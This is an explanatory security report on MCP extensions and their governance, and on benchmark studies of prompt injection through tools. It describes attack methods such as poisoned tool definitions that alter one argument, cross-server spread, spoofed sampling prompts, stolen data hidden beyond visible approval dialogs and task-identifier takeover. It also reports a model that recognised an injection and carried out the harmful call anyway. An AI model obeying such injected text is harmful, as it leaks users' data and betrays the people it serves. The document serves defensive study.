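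*MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic made Tasks generally available in Claude in late November. "Generally available" describes Anthropic's product and doesn't mean that the extension is Stable. Similarly, a product in "public beta" can use an extension at any stage.

### Is delegated review justified?

Alexander favored letting Extension Maintainers approve changes because core review, already "a (often months) long process," would become a bottleneck. The rules add the reassurance that nobody has to support an extension and that extensions are off by default.

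The index of proposals can be used to test the claim about months. Each period in the table runs from the proposal's creation date to the date of the first release or stage that followed. These periods include drafting and waiting for a release date, so the review itself took less time.

| Feature | Proposal created | Release or stage | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, in the core | 20 October 2025 | Core revision, 25 November 2025 | 36 |
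| MCP Apps extension | 21 November 2025 | Dated text, 26 January 2026 | 66 |
| Tasks extension | 27 April 2026 | With the core revision, 28 July 2026 | 92 |
| Multi Round-Trip Requests, in the core | 3 February 2026 | Core revision, 28 July 2026 | 175 |
| Skills extension | 23 April 2026 | Beta, 29 October 2026 | 189 |

"Often months" is a fair description. But Skills, an extension, took longer than either core feature, because a new extension needs a SEP too. Delegation removes the review of later changes, and a change to one field should take far less time to review than a whole new feature. Workload seems a better argument for delegation, because there are only eight Core Maintainers, and reviewing every edit to every extension would leave them less time for the core.

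The protocol does not require clients to support extensions, and some extensions had little client support. *Upstash ships MCP Tasks and Events before the clients support them* reports that ChatGPT did not declare support for Tasks in early October. MCP Apps, by contrast, is live in ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code, among others, according to the maintainers' blog. The maintainers also encourage developers to implement official extensions where possible. In Anthropic's announcement of the July revision, executives at Figma and Intuit both mentioned Apps and Tasks when explaining their plans. A server may also require an extension and reject clients that lack it, so in practice a client may need to support an extension that the protocol leaves optional.

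MCP Apps is off by default, but developers decide whether to switch it on. A developer using the Python SDK can do so for a server by adding one argument to a line of code, according to Model Context Protocol's *Extensions*. People who use the finished application get whatever its developers switched on and never see the default.

Products have also adopted extensions before their review was complete. The Skills extension lets a server supply instructions for using its tools (Smith, 2026, *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*). The hosting company Alpic already supported it when the July release came out, according to Alpic's *MCP 2026-07-28 makes the protocol stateless and the app extensions official*. Skills entered Beta on 29 October, when its maintainers merged a pull request (Lane, 2026, *Skills Over MCP Is Now Officially Beta*), and Anthropic opened it to users of Claude and Claude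 Code on 24 November. Unless Skills has since become Stable, its Extension Maintainers can still make breaking changes without a Core Maintainer vote.

Events, an extension that lets an agent react when something happens in another system, reached users with even less review. OpenAI released part of it in ChatGPT when it was, according to the APIs.io article, still a sketch with no formal proposal. That description comes from a 7 October survey by the software company Upstash and was probably slightly out of date by then, because the index dates the Events proposal to 5 October. Even so, according to the official Model Context Protocol client matrix, a community-maintained list, most Events implementations are older than the Final proposal and follow the draft.

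Tasks is the best evidence that early use has benefits. Reviewers had approved the first version, and developers found its faults by implementing it. More core review might not have found them sooner, and freezing the design early would have left everyone with a worse feature.

But this argument holds only while participants know that they are testing something. Alpic offered Skills in a playground for developers, who could be expected to know this, but most users of ChatGPT or Claude can't be. The amount of review depends on an extension's stage, while the possible harm depends more on how many people use it and what else their agents can do. Delegation is hardest to defend for a Beta extension that a major host has already enabled. It is easy to defend for Experimental work among developers, and SEP-3392 has made it much safer for Stable extensions.

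### Extensions in A2A

A2A, the protocol that connects agents to other agents, also has extensions. In its 2025 versions, an agent lists its extensions on its card, identifies each by a URI, and can mark an extension as required. A client names the extensions it wants in a request header. Anyone can define an extension and publish it under their own URI without approval from A2A's maintainers.

These extensions have the same gap as MCP's third-party ones. The card, like an MCP declaration, contains no evidence that anyone else examined the extension. Those versions predate A2A's first stable release in March 2026. If an extension is presented as backed by the A2A project, a reviewer should look for the maintainers' decision in the project's current governance records, since a URI on a card doesn't prove that backing.

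## What individual capabilities permit and how they were examined

An approval record shows who accepted a capability, but a reviewer also needs to know what the capability lets a server do. Four questions cover most of this:

1. What new authority does the capability grant?
2. Whose text reaches the model?
3. What does the user see?
4. What persists after the call?

The shop's `get_order` tool can read orders. The customer's delivery note reaches the model, the worker sees whatever the host displays, and the result stays in the conversation. Most of the capabilities below permit more than this.

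| Capability | New authority | Whose text reaches the model | What the user sees | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Apps | The server's code runs in a panel inside the host and can request tool calls | The server's, and that of anyone whose data the panel passes on | A panel that the server's developer designed | Saved settings, if the host allows them |
| Tasks | The server can keep working after the client disconnects | The server's, in the result and in questions along the way | Whatever progress the host displays | The task, its result and its identifier |
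| Skills | None directly, but the instructions can steer other tools | The server operator's | The name of the source server, if the host displays it | Any copy the host keeps |
| Events | Something outside the conversation can start the agent's work | That of whoever caused the event | Possibly nothing at the time | The subscription |
| Server Cards | None, but a client can learn about a server before connecting | The server operator's, if the host passes on the description | A name and description, if the host displays them | Any copy the client keeps |
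| URL-mode elicitation | The server can ask the user to open a web page | Little, because the user's input bypasses the client | A domain and a request for consent | Any access the user granted on that page |
| Sampling | The server can use the host's model | The server's, as a prompt | An approval request, if the host displays one | Whatever the model returned to the server |

### Akamai's analysis of the July revision

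In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri examined the July 2026 revision for Akamai, a network security company. They list three risks that the revision removes or reduces and five that it introduces. SC Media covered their findings on 25 June in *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), so their analysis is of the release candidate, a month before the final text.

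Removing protocol sessions ended one kind of hijacking, in which an attacker who obtained a session identifier could impersonate its owner. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, the new version also requires servers to wait for a client's request before prompting users, which earlier versions only recommended. A malicious server can still prompt the user during any call that the user or agent makes.

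The third improvement is stricter use of OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another service. But Kale (2026) points out in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP requires no authentication by default. The stricter rules therefore help only on servers whose operators use them.

The loss of sessions also created work for developers. When a server pauses to ask the worker for an order number, it can give the client an object that records where it stopped, and the client sends the object back with the answer. Akamai's researchers warn that an attacker could alter this object, or guess an identifier that belongs to someone else, to take over another user's workflow or read their data. The attack works only if the server uses predictable identifiers or doesn't check whether the object has changed. The specification calls for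 this check, but Zavodchik and colleagues note that it sets no standard method.

The identifiers that replaced sessions, such as the number of a shopping basket, also pass through the model. The maintainers consider this an advantage because the model can reason about the identifiers and use them with several tools. Kale sees a risk because anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation may be able to use an identifier as a credential. In May, Jones (2026) warned in *MCP Is Growing Up*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, against letting such an identifier become "a magic token with unlimited power". People close to the project therefore knew of the problem two months before the release and left each server's developer to solve it.

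Akamai also warns that a server may expose another customer's data if it decides on access using an unverified claim that a client put in `_meta`. Akamai describes `_meta` as new, but SDKs already used it to trace requests before this revision. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification also allowed a server using Tasks to put a string in `_meta` that the host could pass to the model as an immediate result. A reviewer should therefore also check what reads `_meta` on older connections.

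The revision also copies each request's method and tool name into HTTP headers, so a gateway can route the request without reading its body. If the header and body disagree, a security filter may approve one operation while the server performs another. Before Akamai's analysis appeared, the project had required servers to reject such requests. A gateway that reads only headers still depends on every server behind it to check that the two match.

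Developers can also have individual tool arguments copied into headers. Akamai's researchers point out that if a developer picks an argument that contains a password or personal data, every proxy and logging system along the route can see it. Rejecting requests whose header and body differ doesn't prevent this, because the two match.

### Interfaces inside the conversation

Akamai's other two concerns are MCP Apps and Tasks. With MCP Apps, the shop's server could display an order as a panel with buttons. Salomon, Yosef and Chafik (2025), in *MCP Apps* (SEP-1865), acknowledge that hosts may have to run interfaces from servers they don't trust, and propose four protections:

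- The host runs each interface in a sandboxed iframe, a web page inside another page with restricted permissions.
- Servers declare their interface templates in advance, so the host can inspect the HTML before displaying it.
- The interface communicates with the host through messages that the host can log.
- The host can ask for the user's approval before the interface calls a tool.

Only the sandbox and the message format are mandatory for every host. Inspection and approval are optional. The release-candidate post adds that a tool call made by clicking a button in a panel goes through the same consent process as a direct tool call. But confirmation prompts for tool calls are only recommended (a SHOULD), so in some hosts a click may trigger a tool without a prompt.

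Akamai is concerned about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script in a web page's content and it runs when someone else opens the page. For example, a customer could put a script in the delivery note, and a badly written order panel would run it on the worker's screen. The sandbox should keep the script away from the rest of the host, but the script could still display a fake login form or send the panel's data to the attacker.

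Salomon and colleagues anticipated hostile servers, but in this example neither the server nor its template is malicious, and the harmful text arrives later with the data. Their design separates templates from data so that hosts can load templates early and reuse them. A host can therefore approve a template before seeing the data that will fill it. An inspector can still catch the flaw by checking how the template inserts outside text. The SEP's short security section doesn't mention this, though it refers readers to the full specification for the complete threat model.

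The sandbox does not protect a user who types a password into a deceptive panel. The Model Context Protocol documentation says that "hosts can safely render third-party apps without trusting the server author completely," which is reasonable for the host's own page and cookies but overstates the protection for users.

The sandbox also has deliberate openings. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) studies apps in ChatGPT, which use MCP together with functions that OpenAI provides. An app's interface runs in an inner iframe, and an outer iframe passes its requests to the host. The interface can save preferences across sessions, request more screen space, attach files the user uploaded to the conversation, and call the app's own server. The paper examines how one app can use OpenAI's functions to poison the context that other apps depend on. A sandbox can't prevent this because the host provides these functions.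 OpenAI's framework influenced the design of MCP Apps but is a separate product, so a reviewer needs the list of functions for each host.

### Long-running work

With Tasks, the most important of the four questions is what persists. A server that accepts a long job returns an identifier, and anyone who presents that identifier later may be able to collect the result. The security section of SEP-2663, the Model Context Protocol proposal for the extension, requires identifiers that outsiders can't guess and a check on every task request that the client has permission to access the task. It also describes the removal of the listing method as a security improvement. Hosts must treat questions that arrive during a task with the same caution as any other question from a server.

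The published extension omits the permission check. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by a researcher at the AI security company Mindgard, compared the two texts and found the other three points in the extension, word for word and in the same order. A server could therefore follow every rule in the extension and still let anyone with a task's identifier get its result, cancel it or respond to its prompts.

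The project's public history suggests that the sentence's omission from the extension was accidental. The edit that added the sentence to the SEP also created the extension's security section without it, so nobody deleted it. The conformance suite's maintainers knew of the requirement but excluded it from testing because testers can't tell from messages whether a server checked permissions. They excluded the rule about unguessable identifiers for a similar reason, yet the extension includes that rule.

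Reviewers had therefore identified the right safeguard, but nobody compared the accepted proposal with the text that developers would follow. mcpkit's *Tasks v2 Migration* dates the SEP's Final status to 15 May 2026, only 18 days after the SEP was created. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), the company found the omission on 27 July, the day before the release, informed the maintainers on 30 July and published on 20 August. Anyone reviewing Tasks should look for the sentence in the current text and, whether or not it is there, ask the server's developer about the check.

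The core specification requires servers to validate access tokens and to return no data to unauthorized parties. Mindgard argues that this clause is about whether a token was issued for the server, and that a valid token doesn't show that its holder owns a particular task. The clause can be read more broadly to cover task ownership, but developers would have to work out the ownership check themselves. None of the six steps in the project's own guide to building a Tasks server is a permission check.

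The identifier is also easy to expose. SEP-2663 requires clients to put it in an HTTP header so load balancers can send each request to the right machine. As with the headers Akamai discusses, proxies and logs can record it. The SEP also lets servers use the identifier as a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. A server that skips the ownership check has no other defence against someone who obtains it.

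The SEP's security section does not address Akamai's last concern, which is the resources that background work uses. A client can start a resource-intensive job with one simple request and then disconnect, and enough of these jobs could overload the server. The section sets no limits on the number of tasks or the resources they use. Cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that those resources are freed, because the server only has to acknowledge the request and may continue working. The original 2025 proposal for Tasks included rate limits and limits on how long servers keep results, according to Mindgard, but the redesign dropped the rate limits.

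### Skills

Through the Skills extension, servers supply instructions called skills, which can include scripts. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that hosts read skills through Resources, the protocol's existing method for offering read-only data. For the shop, a skill might describe when to offer a refund and which tools to use.

The usual advice about prompt injection is hard to apply to skills. A host can tell the model to treat a delivery note as data and ignore any instructions in it, but a skill is useful only if the model follows its instructions, so the host has to decide how far to trust the skill's author.

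The extension's designers recognised this. Arcade.dev's *Skills Over MCP Explained* summarises their rules. Skills are untrusted input, and a host may not run a skill's embedded commands without the user's approval for that skill. Hosts should also disclose which server supplied each skill. A skill can contain at most 512 files and 16 MB, and each file comes with a hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. A server that supplies both a file and its hash can replace both, so a host has to keep the hash it approved to detect changes.

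Outside research on skills mostly concerns public registries. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 registry entries, or about one in 630. An organisation usually knows who runs the servers it connects to, so skills from those servers may be safer than a random registry entry, but they may contain the same careless mistakes.

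In June 2026 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). The rule against automatic commands might not have stopped it, because a model that reads installation steps as ordinary instructions can carry them out with a command-line tool it already has. The user's main protection is then that tool's approval prompt, which the Skills extension doesn't control.

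### Events and Server Cards

The Events capability gives people outside the conversation some influence over when the agent works. At the shop, the worker starts every exchange with the assistant by typing. If the assistant also responds to new emails, a customer can start an exchange by sending one, and the model will read what the customer wrote. If the email arrives at three in the morning, there may be nobody watching the screen to refuse a tool call.

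Akamai's and Kale's analyses are both older than the Events proposal, so neither is evidence of whether the review missed something.

Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, documents its own events extension, an earlier design that gives some idea of what to check. In this design, a server sends each event directly to an address that the recipient supplied and signs it with a shared secret. The signature lets the recipient confirm who sent the event, but the event may contain text written by a stranger. Smithery takes no part in delivery, so it cannot filter that text. Subscriptions end if the recipient stops refreshing them, which limits how long a forgotten one can keep waking the agent.

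A Server Card does much less. *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* describes it as a static document, usually at a standard web address, that a client can read before connecting. It contains the server's name, version and description. In May, when the extension was still experimental, *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* (dsp-ant, 2026) proposed adding it to an official SDK. The Model Context Protocol index now lists the SEP as Final. The card omits the server's tools by design, so a reviewer cannot use it to check the tool definitions that the model will read.

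The main danger is that a false Server Card could lead a client to the wrong server. A separate draft on server discovery at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists forged documents, hijacked domain names and sensitive data among its security topics, and includes a signature for checking a document's integrity. The draft covers a related design, so its list suggests what to check in a Server Card implementation but isn't evidence that Server Cards have those faults.

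### Sending the user to a web page

Sometimes a server needs a password, a payment or access to the user's account on another service. If the user typed a password into a form in the host, the client would see it. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (SEP-1036; Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed that the server supply a web address instead. The user opens it in a browser and completes the step there, so the secret never passes through the client or the model.

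Their security section is the most specific of those discussed here. Clients must accept only HTTPS addresses, display the domain, get consent before opening the page, and check that the address doesn't send the client's requests to internal systems. Servers must verify that the person who completes the page is the one who started the request. Without that check, an attacker could start a request and persuade someone else to finish it, which might attach the victim's account to the attacker's session.

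The proposal also bans web addresses from ordinary forms. A host can then refuse to display clickable links there, and users learn to expect links only after a consent prompt.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, discusses clients that open addresses or execute commands from a server without checking them, and gives a known vulnerability, CVE-2025-6514, as its example. A malicious server could exploit such a client to run code on the user's machine even if the model behaved correctly. The SEP's rules therefore address the right problem, but they don't repair a client whose developers ignore them.

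The SEP's security section, however, uses a lower-case "must", which has no special force under BCP 14. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate protocol whose elicitation rules are based on MCP's July 2026 text, uses capitals when it requires clients to display the destination and obtain consent. A reviewer should check which form appears in the MCP revision in use.

The capability also changed after the Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 introduced it with a warning that its design might change. In the talk *URL Elicitation deep dive*, Barbettini (2026) explained that a server could send an address "at any time". The July revision ended this by tying every server request to a client's request. Users now have some context for the prompt but still have to judge whether an unfamiliar domain is genuine.

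Access that a user grants on the page can last for months after the call. If the worker connects the shop's server to an email account, the server holds that permission, and the host may have no record of what it covers. The worker would probably have to go to the email provider to withdraw it.

### Sampling

Sampling lets a server request text from the host's model, reversing the usual direction of requests. A server for digital books could use the user's model to write an introduction to each book, so its operator would not have to pay for a separate model. The feature has been in the specification since November 2024, before SEPs existed, so it has no original security section to compare with later findings.

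*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a malicious server that uses sampling to run its own unrelated jobs at the user's expense. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) notes that a server can label its prompt as coming from the user, and that the specification doesn't require hosts to display the difference. The researchers examined Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none visually distinguished these messages from the user's own. Three hosts are a small sample, and their developers may have changed them since, but the missing requirement affects any host.

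The project later reached a similar judgement. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577, April 2026) calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it opens a way for prompt injection and data leaks. Sampling had been released about 17 months earlier.

### Why deprecated features remain in use

SEP-2577 deprecated all three features mainly because few people used them and they were a lot of work to support. It lists security as an additional benefit.

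Roots lets a client tell a server which folders to work in. Servers don't have to stay within those folders, so Roots never limited what a server could reach. It also reveals something about the user's files. Tool parameters, resource addresses and server configuration replace it. Logging lets servers send log messages to the client, but existing logging tools do this better.

For sampling, the SEP recommends that servers call a model provider directly. This removes the server's access to the user's model. The server can still send the user's data to a model, but its operator now chooses the provider, and the host can't ask for approval or inspect the prompt. The security benefit is therefore smaller than the SEP suggests if the server handles confidential data. Jones adds that direct calls can make servers harder to move between providers.

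The Model Context Protocol deprecation policy, SEP-2596, requires at least twelve months between the release of the revision that marks a core feature as deprecated and the feature's removal. For these three features, that revision was released on 28 July 2026, so they will still be in the March 2027 release. The first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 can remove them, but the Core Maintainers can keep deprecated features indefinitely.

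The maintainers chose a one-year warning period to give SDK developers one six-month release cycle to help people migrate and everyone else another cycle to do it. The project had also set a bad precedent by adding support for sending requests in batches in March 2025 and removing it that June with no warning period.

The Core Maintainers can shorten the wait before removing a dangerous feature to 90 days if the problem can't be fixed in place and there is either a published security advisory or documented exploitation. A general weakness, such as sampling's openness to injection, doesn't meet that test by itself. Under the policy, removing a feature after the normal period doesn't require a new SEP. The release-candidate post states that it does, but the policy is the formal rule.

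Under SEP-2577, messages were supposed to stay the same during this period, but other changes in the July revision altered them. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients now set the log level on each request, and a server must not send log messages for a request that doesn't set one. This should reduce the log floods that *When MCP Servers Attack* describes as a way to overwhelm a client, at least from servers that follow the rule.

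Sampling changed more. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python SDK, a server that sends a sampling request in the old way on a July 2026 connection gets an error. But Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the server can put the same request inside its reply to an ordinary call, and that the client handles it with the same code as before. An organisation that blocks sampling by filtering for the old method name would miss these requests. Not declaring sampling in the client is a more reliable way to switch it off.

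Removing the feature from the specification won't end its use everywhere, because software can keep it for connections that use an older revision. Official top-tier SDKs have to mark deprecated features for developers, and the Python SDK displays a warning the first time a program uses one. The protocol's messages contain no such warning, so developers who don't use an official SDK have to find out from the documentation that a feature is deprecated.

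## What experiments show about prompt injection through tools

A capability's design shows whose text can reach the model, but only experiments can measure how often a model acts on hostile text. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. Published rates for MCP range from 0% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in the model, the application around it, the attacker's persistence and how researchers defined success.

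### The early benchmarks

InjecAgent, from 2024, has 1,054 test cases in which a tool returns data containing an attacker's instructions. Each case lasts one turn in a simulated environment. AgentDojo, from the same year, has 629 security tests in which the agent works over several turns in an environment that changes as it acts. According to *Breaking the Protocol*, attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in 24% to 48% of InjecAgent cases, and against the best agent in AgentDojo in fewer than 25% of cases.

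Both benchmarks put the attack in a tool's result, whereas *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts it in a tool's definition. The tests used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and each test added one poisoned definition to the genuine ones. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned definition. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases.

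The most effective attacks kept the tool call the user wanted but changed one argument, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds of attack that made the model call an unrelated tool. A confirmation prompt that displays only the tool's name would therefore not reveal these attacks.

Wang and colleagues also copied InjecAgent's instructions into tool descriptions, where they worked in at most 0.1% of cases. The researchers suggest that an instruction in the latest tool result stands out to the model, while one in a long list of definitions needs a condition that makes it relevant. Whatever the reason, a vendor's good result on poisoned tool output is poor evidence of resistance to poisoned definitions.

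In *MCPTox*, more capable models were often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning in four Qwen3 models raised their average attack success rate from 15.0% to 44.5%. Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to more capable models being better at following instructions. That explanation was plausible for the models of 2025 but doesn't fit newer results.

### Where current models stand

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), run in July 2026, is the closest successor to *MCPTox*. It tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. Each agent had a benign server, a malicious one and a folder containing a fake secret. A separate server at the attacker's address logged any requests it received.

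Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed tests, but the rate varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The three newest Claude models all stayed below 2%, while two from the previous generation were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate instead rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think that each company's investment in training for resistance matters more than a model's size or age. They also acknowledge that all their scenarios build on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training, and new attacks could succeed more often.

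The study counts several outcomes as successful attacks. In 12.1% of the successful attacks, the secret reached the attacker's address, and in another 23.0%, the address received a request without the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the model made the harmful call but the address received nothing. Most of these were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built only to record the call, but a real attacker's server would have received whatever the call contained.

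Only 10 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A host that looks for warnings in the model's output can't assume that a warning means the model didn't make the call.

Fixed test cases also miss how attackers adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The attackers controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a tool result. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's capability was only weakly correlated with its resistance.

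Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, because the attackers could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But most of the 41 scenarios also required the model's final reply to hide the attack, which made success harder. The rates are also per attempt, so at 0.5% an attacker needs about 200 attempts for each success. A customer who can fill in delivery notes could make that many fairly easily.

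Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported on in February 2026, shows how repeated attempts affect an attacker's chance of success. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some of the test cases probably resisted however often the attacker tried.

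According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content from tools in OpenAI's tests, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to generate the direct attacks.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
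|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool definitions (Shaikh and Montaruli) | Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| | Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Attacks hidden in tool content (TechRepublic) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
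| Graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |

These tests differ too much to support a single ranking, and they lag behind the models in use. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. OpenAI's card cautions about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings," and the same caution applies to injection tests.

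### MCP compared with direct tool calls

In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot tried to determine whether MCP itself makes injection worse, which none of the tests above shows. They compared agents that reached their tools through MCP with agents that called equivalent tools directly, keeping the injected text, prompting and network delay the same. They used 847 attack scenarios: 312 from InjecAgent, 398 from AgentDojo and 137 new ones. Four of the five MCP servers were for files, Git, a database and Slack, and the fifth was built to misbehave. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024.

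| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Injection through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's main claim is that MCP raises attack success by "23–41%". These are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase in the paper's table, 16.6 points. The sampling row has no baseline and concerns a feature that the July 2026 revision deprecated. Without that row, attack success still roughly doubles, from a simple average of 26.4% without MCP to 53.7% with it across the other three rows.

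Other figures are harder to reconcile. A second table gives attack success rates through MCP of 51.2% for the InjecAgent scenarios and 38.7% for the AgentDojo ones. If those rates cover all 710 adapted scenarios, the 137 new ones would need a success rate of about 97% to bring the overall rate to 52.8%, but no attack type in the main table exceeds 67.2%. The tables may use different models or weights, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Maloyan and Namiot also say they analysed version 1.0 of the specification, from December 2024, but MCP has no revision with that number or date.

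A model receives only the text that the host puts in its context, not MCP's messages. So if the tools and the injected text were the same in both conditions, it isn't clear why injection through a resource should succeed so much more often with MCP. The paper's explanation, that MCP doesn't isolate servers from one another, accounts for attacks that spread between servers but not for injection through a resource.

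The evidence that MCP doubles the danger is therefore weak and comes from old models. The results on combining servers are more useful because they follow from how hosts work. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the compromised server was the only one connected, and 78.3% of the time when four uncompromised servers were connected too. A system prompt instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

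### The price of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot then measured what happens if the host enforces such a rule itself. Strict isolation blocks all data from passing between servers, while the intermediate setting allows it if the user agrees.

| Data flow between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| With the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
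| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user halves the attack success rate and lowers task completion by about seven points. Strict isolation stops most of the remaining attacks, but more than a third of tasks fail because many useful tasks need two servers. The shop's assistant, for example, could no longer look up an order on one server and email the customer through another.

Isolation is one part of AttestMCP, the paper's proposed protocol extension. A recognised authority, such as the company behind a host, signs a certificate that lists what a server may do. Each message carries a code that proves which server sent it and reveals any alteration. It also carries a timestamp and a one-time number, which prevent an attacker from resending it. The host labels sampling requests with their origin. In the paper's tests, AttestMCP cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added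 a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

That result probably overstates the protection users would get. AttestMCP is supposed to ask for permission by default, which would correspond to a cross-server attack success rate of 31.7%. But the paper reports 8.7% for AttestMCP, the same as for strict isolation. On these numbers, users can't expect both 12.4% attack success and 87.4% task completion. The tests also assumed that users read every permission request carefully, and they didn't include attacks designed to get around the scheme.

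Certificates also can't show that a text is harmless under any setting, because they only prove who sent it. A malicious server with a valid certificate can sign its own poisoned description, and the shop's honest server would sign the customer's delivery note along with everything else it returns. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to content of this kind and accept that a protocol can't fix it.

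### Seven hosts and four attacks

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven finished applications that act as MCP hosts, though the paper calls them clients. In November 2025, the researchers connected them to a malicious server and tried four kinds of tool poisoning, which aimed to read sensitive files, log the user's tool calls, create a misleading link, and download and run a script. A result is "safe" if the host prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if the attack finished undetected.

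| Host | Model | Reading files | Logging tool use | Misleading link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
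| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

In their summary, Huang and colleagues report attack success rates of 0% for Claude Desktop and 100% for Cursor. Each rate is based on only four tests, and one of the attacks on Claude Desktop partly succeeded. They name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, but Continue, Claude Code and Gemini CLI had the same totals as Claude Desktop, and Cline failed one test outright.

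Cursor displayed little of what a tool call contained and gave no warning about risky operations. Cline showed the arguments more fully and recognised known injection patterns. The misleading link failed in Gemini CLI and Claude Code because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that such links couldn't appear. Continue created the link, but users could see the real address by hovering over it. When a server registered tool descriptions, five of the seven hosts didn't check them at all, and the other two didn't check them thoroughly.

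Approval dialogs gave users limited protection. Some hosts made the user scroll sideways to see a whole argument, so an attacker could place stolen data beyond the visible part. A host could therefore follow MCP's recommendation to display a call's arguments and still leave the user little chance of noticing the theft.

It is hard to say how much of the protection came from the hosts. Huang and colleagues attribute several of the safe results to refusals by the model, and they found no injection detection in Continue or Claude Code. But three hosts that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had different results from one another, so the application mattered too. Cursor's model is unknown, so its four failures could have come from the host, the model or both.

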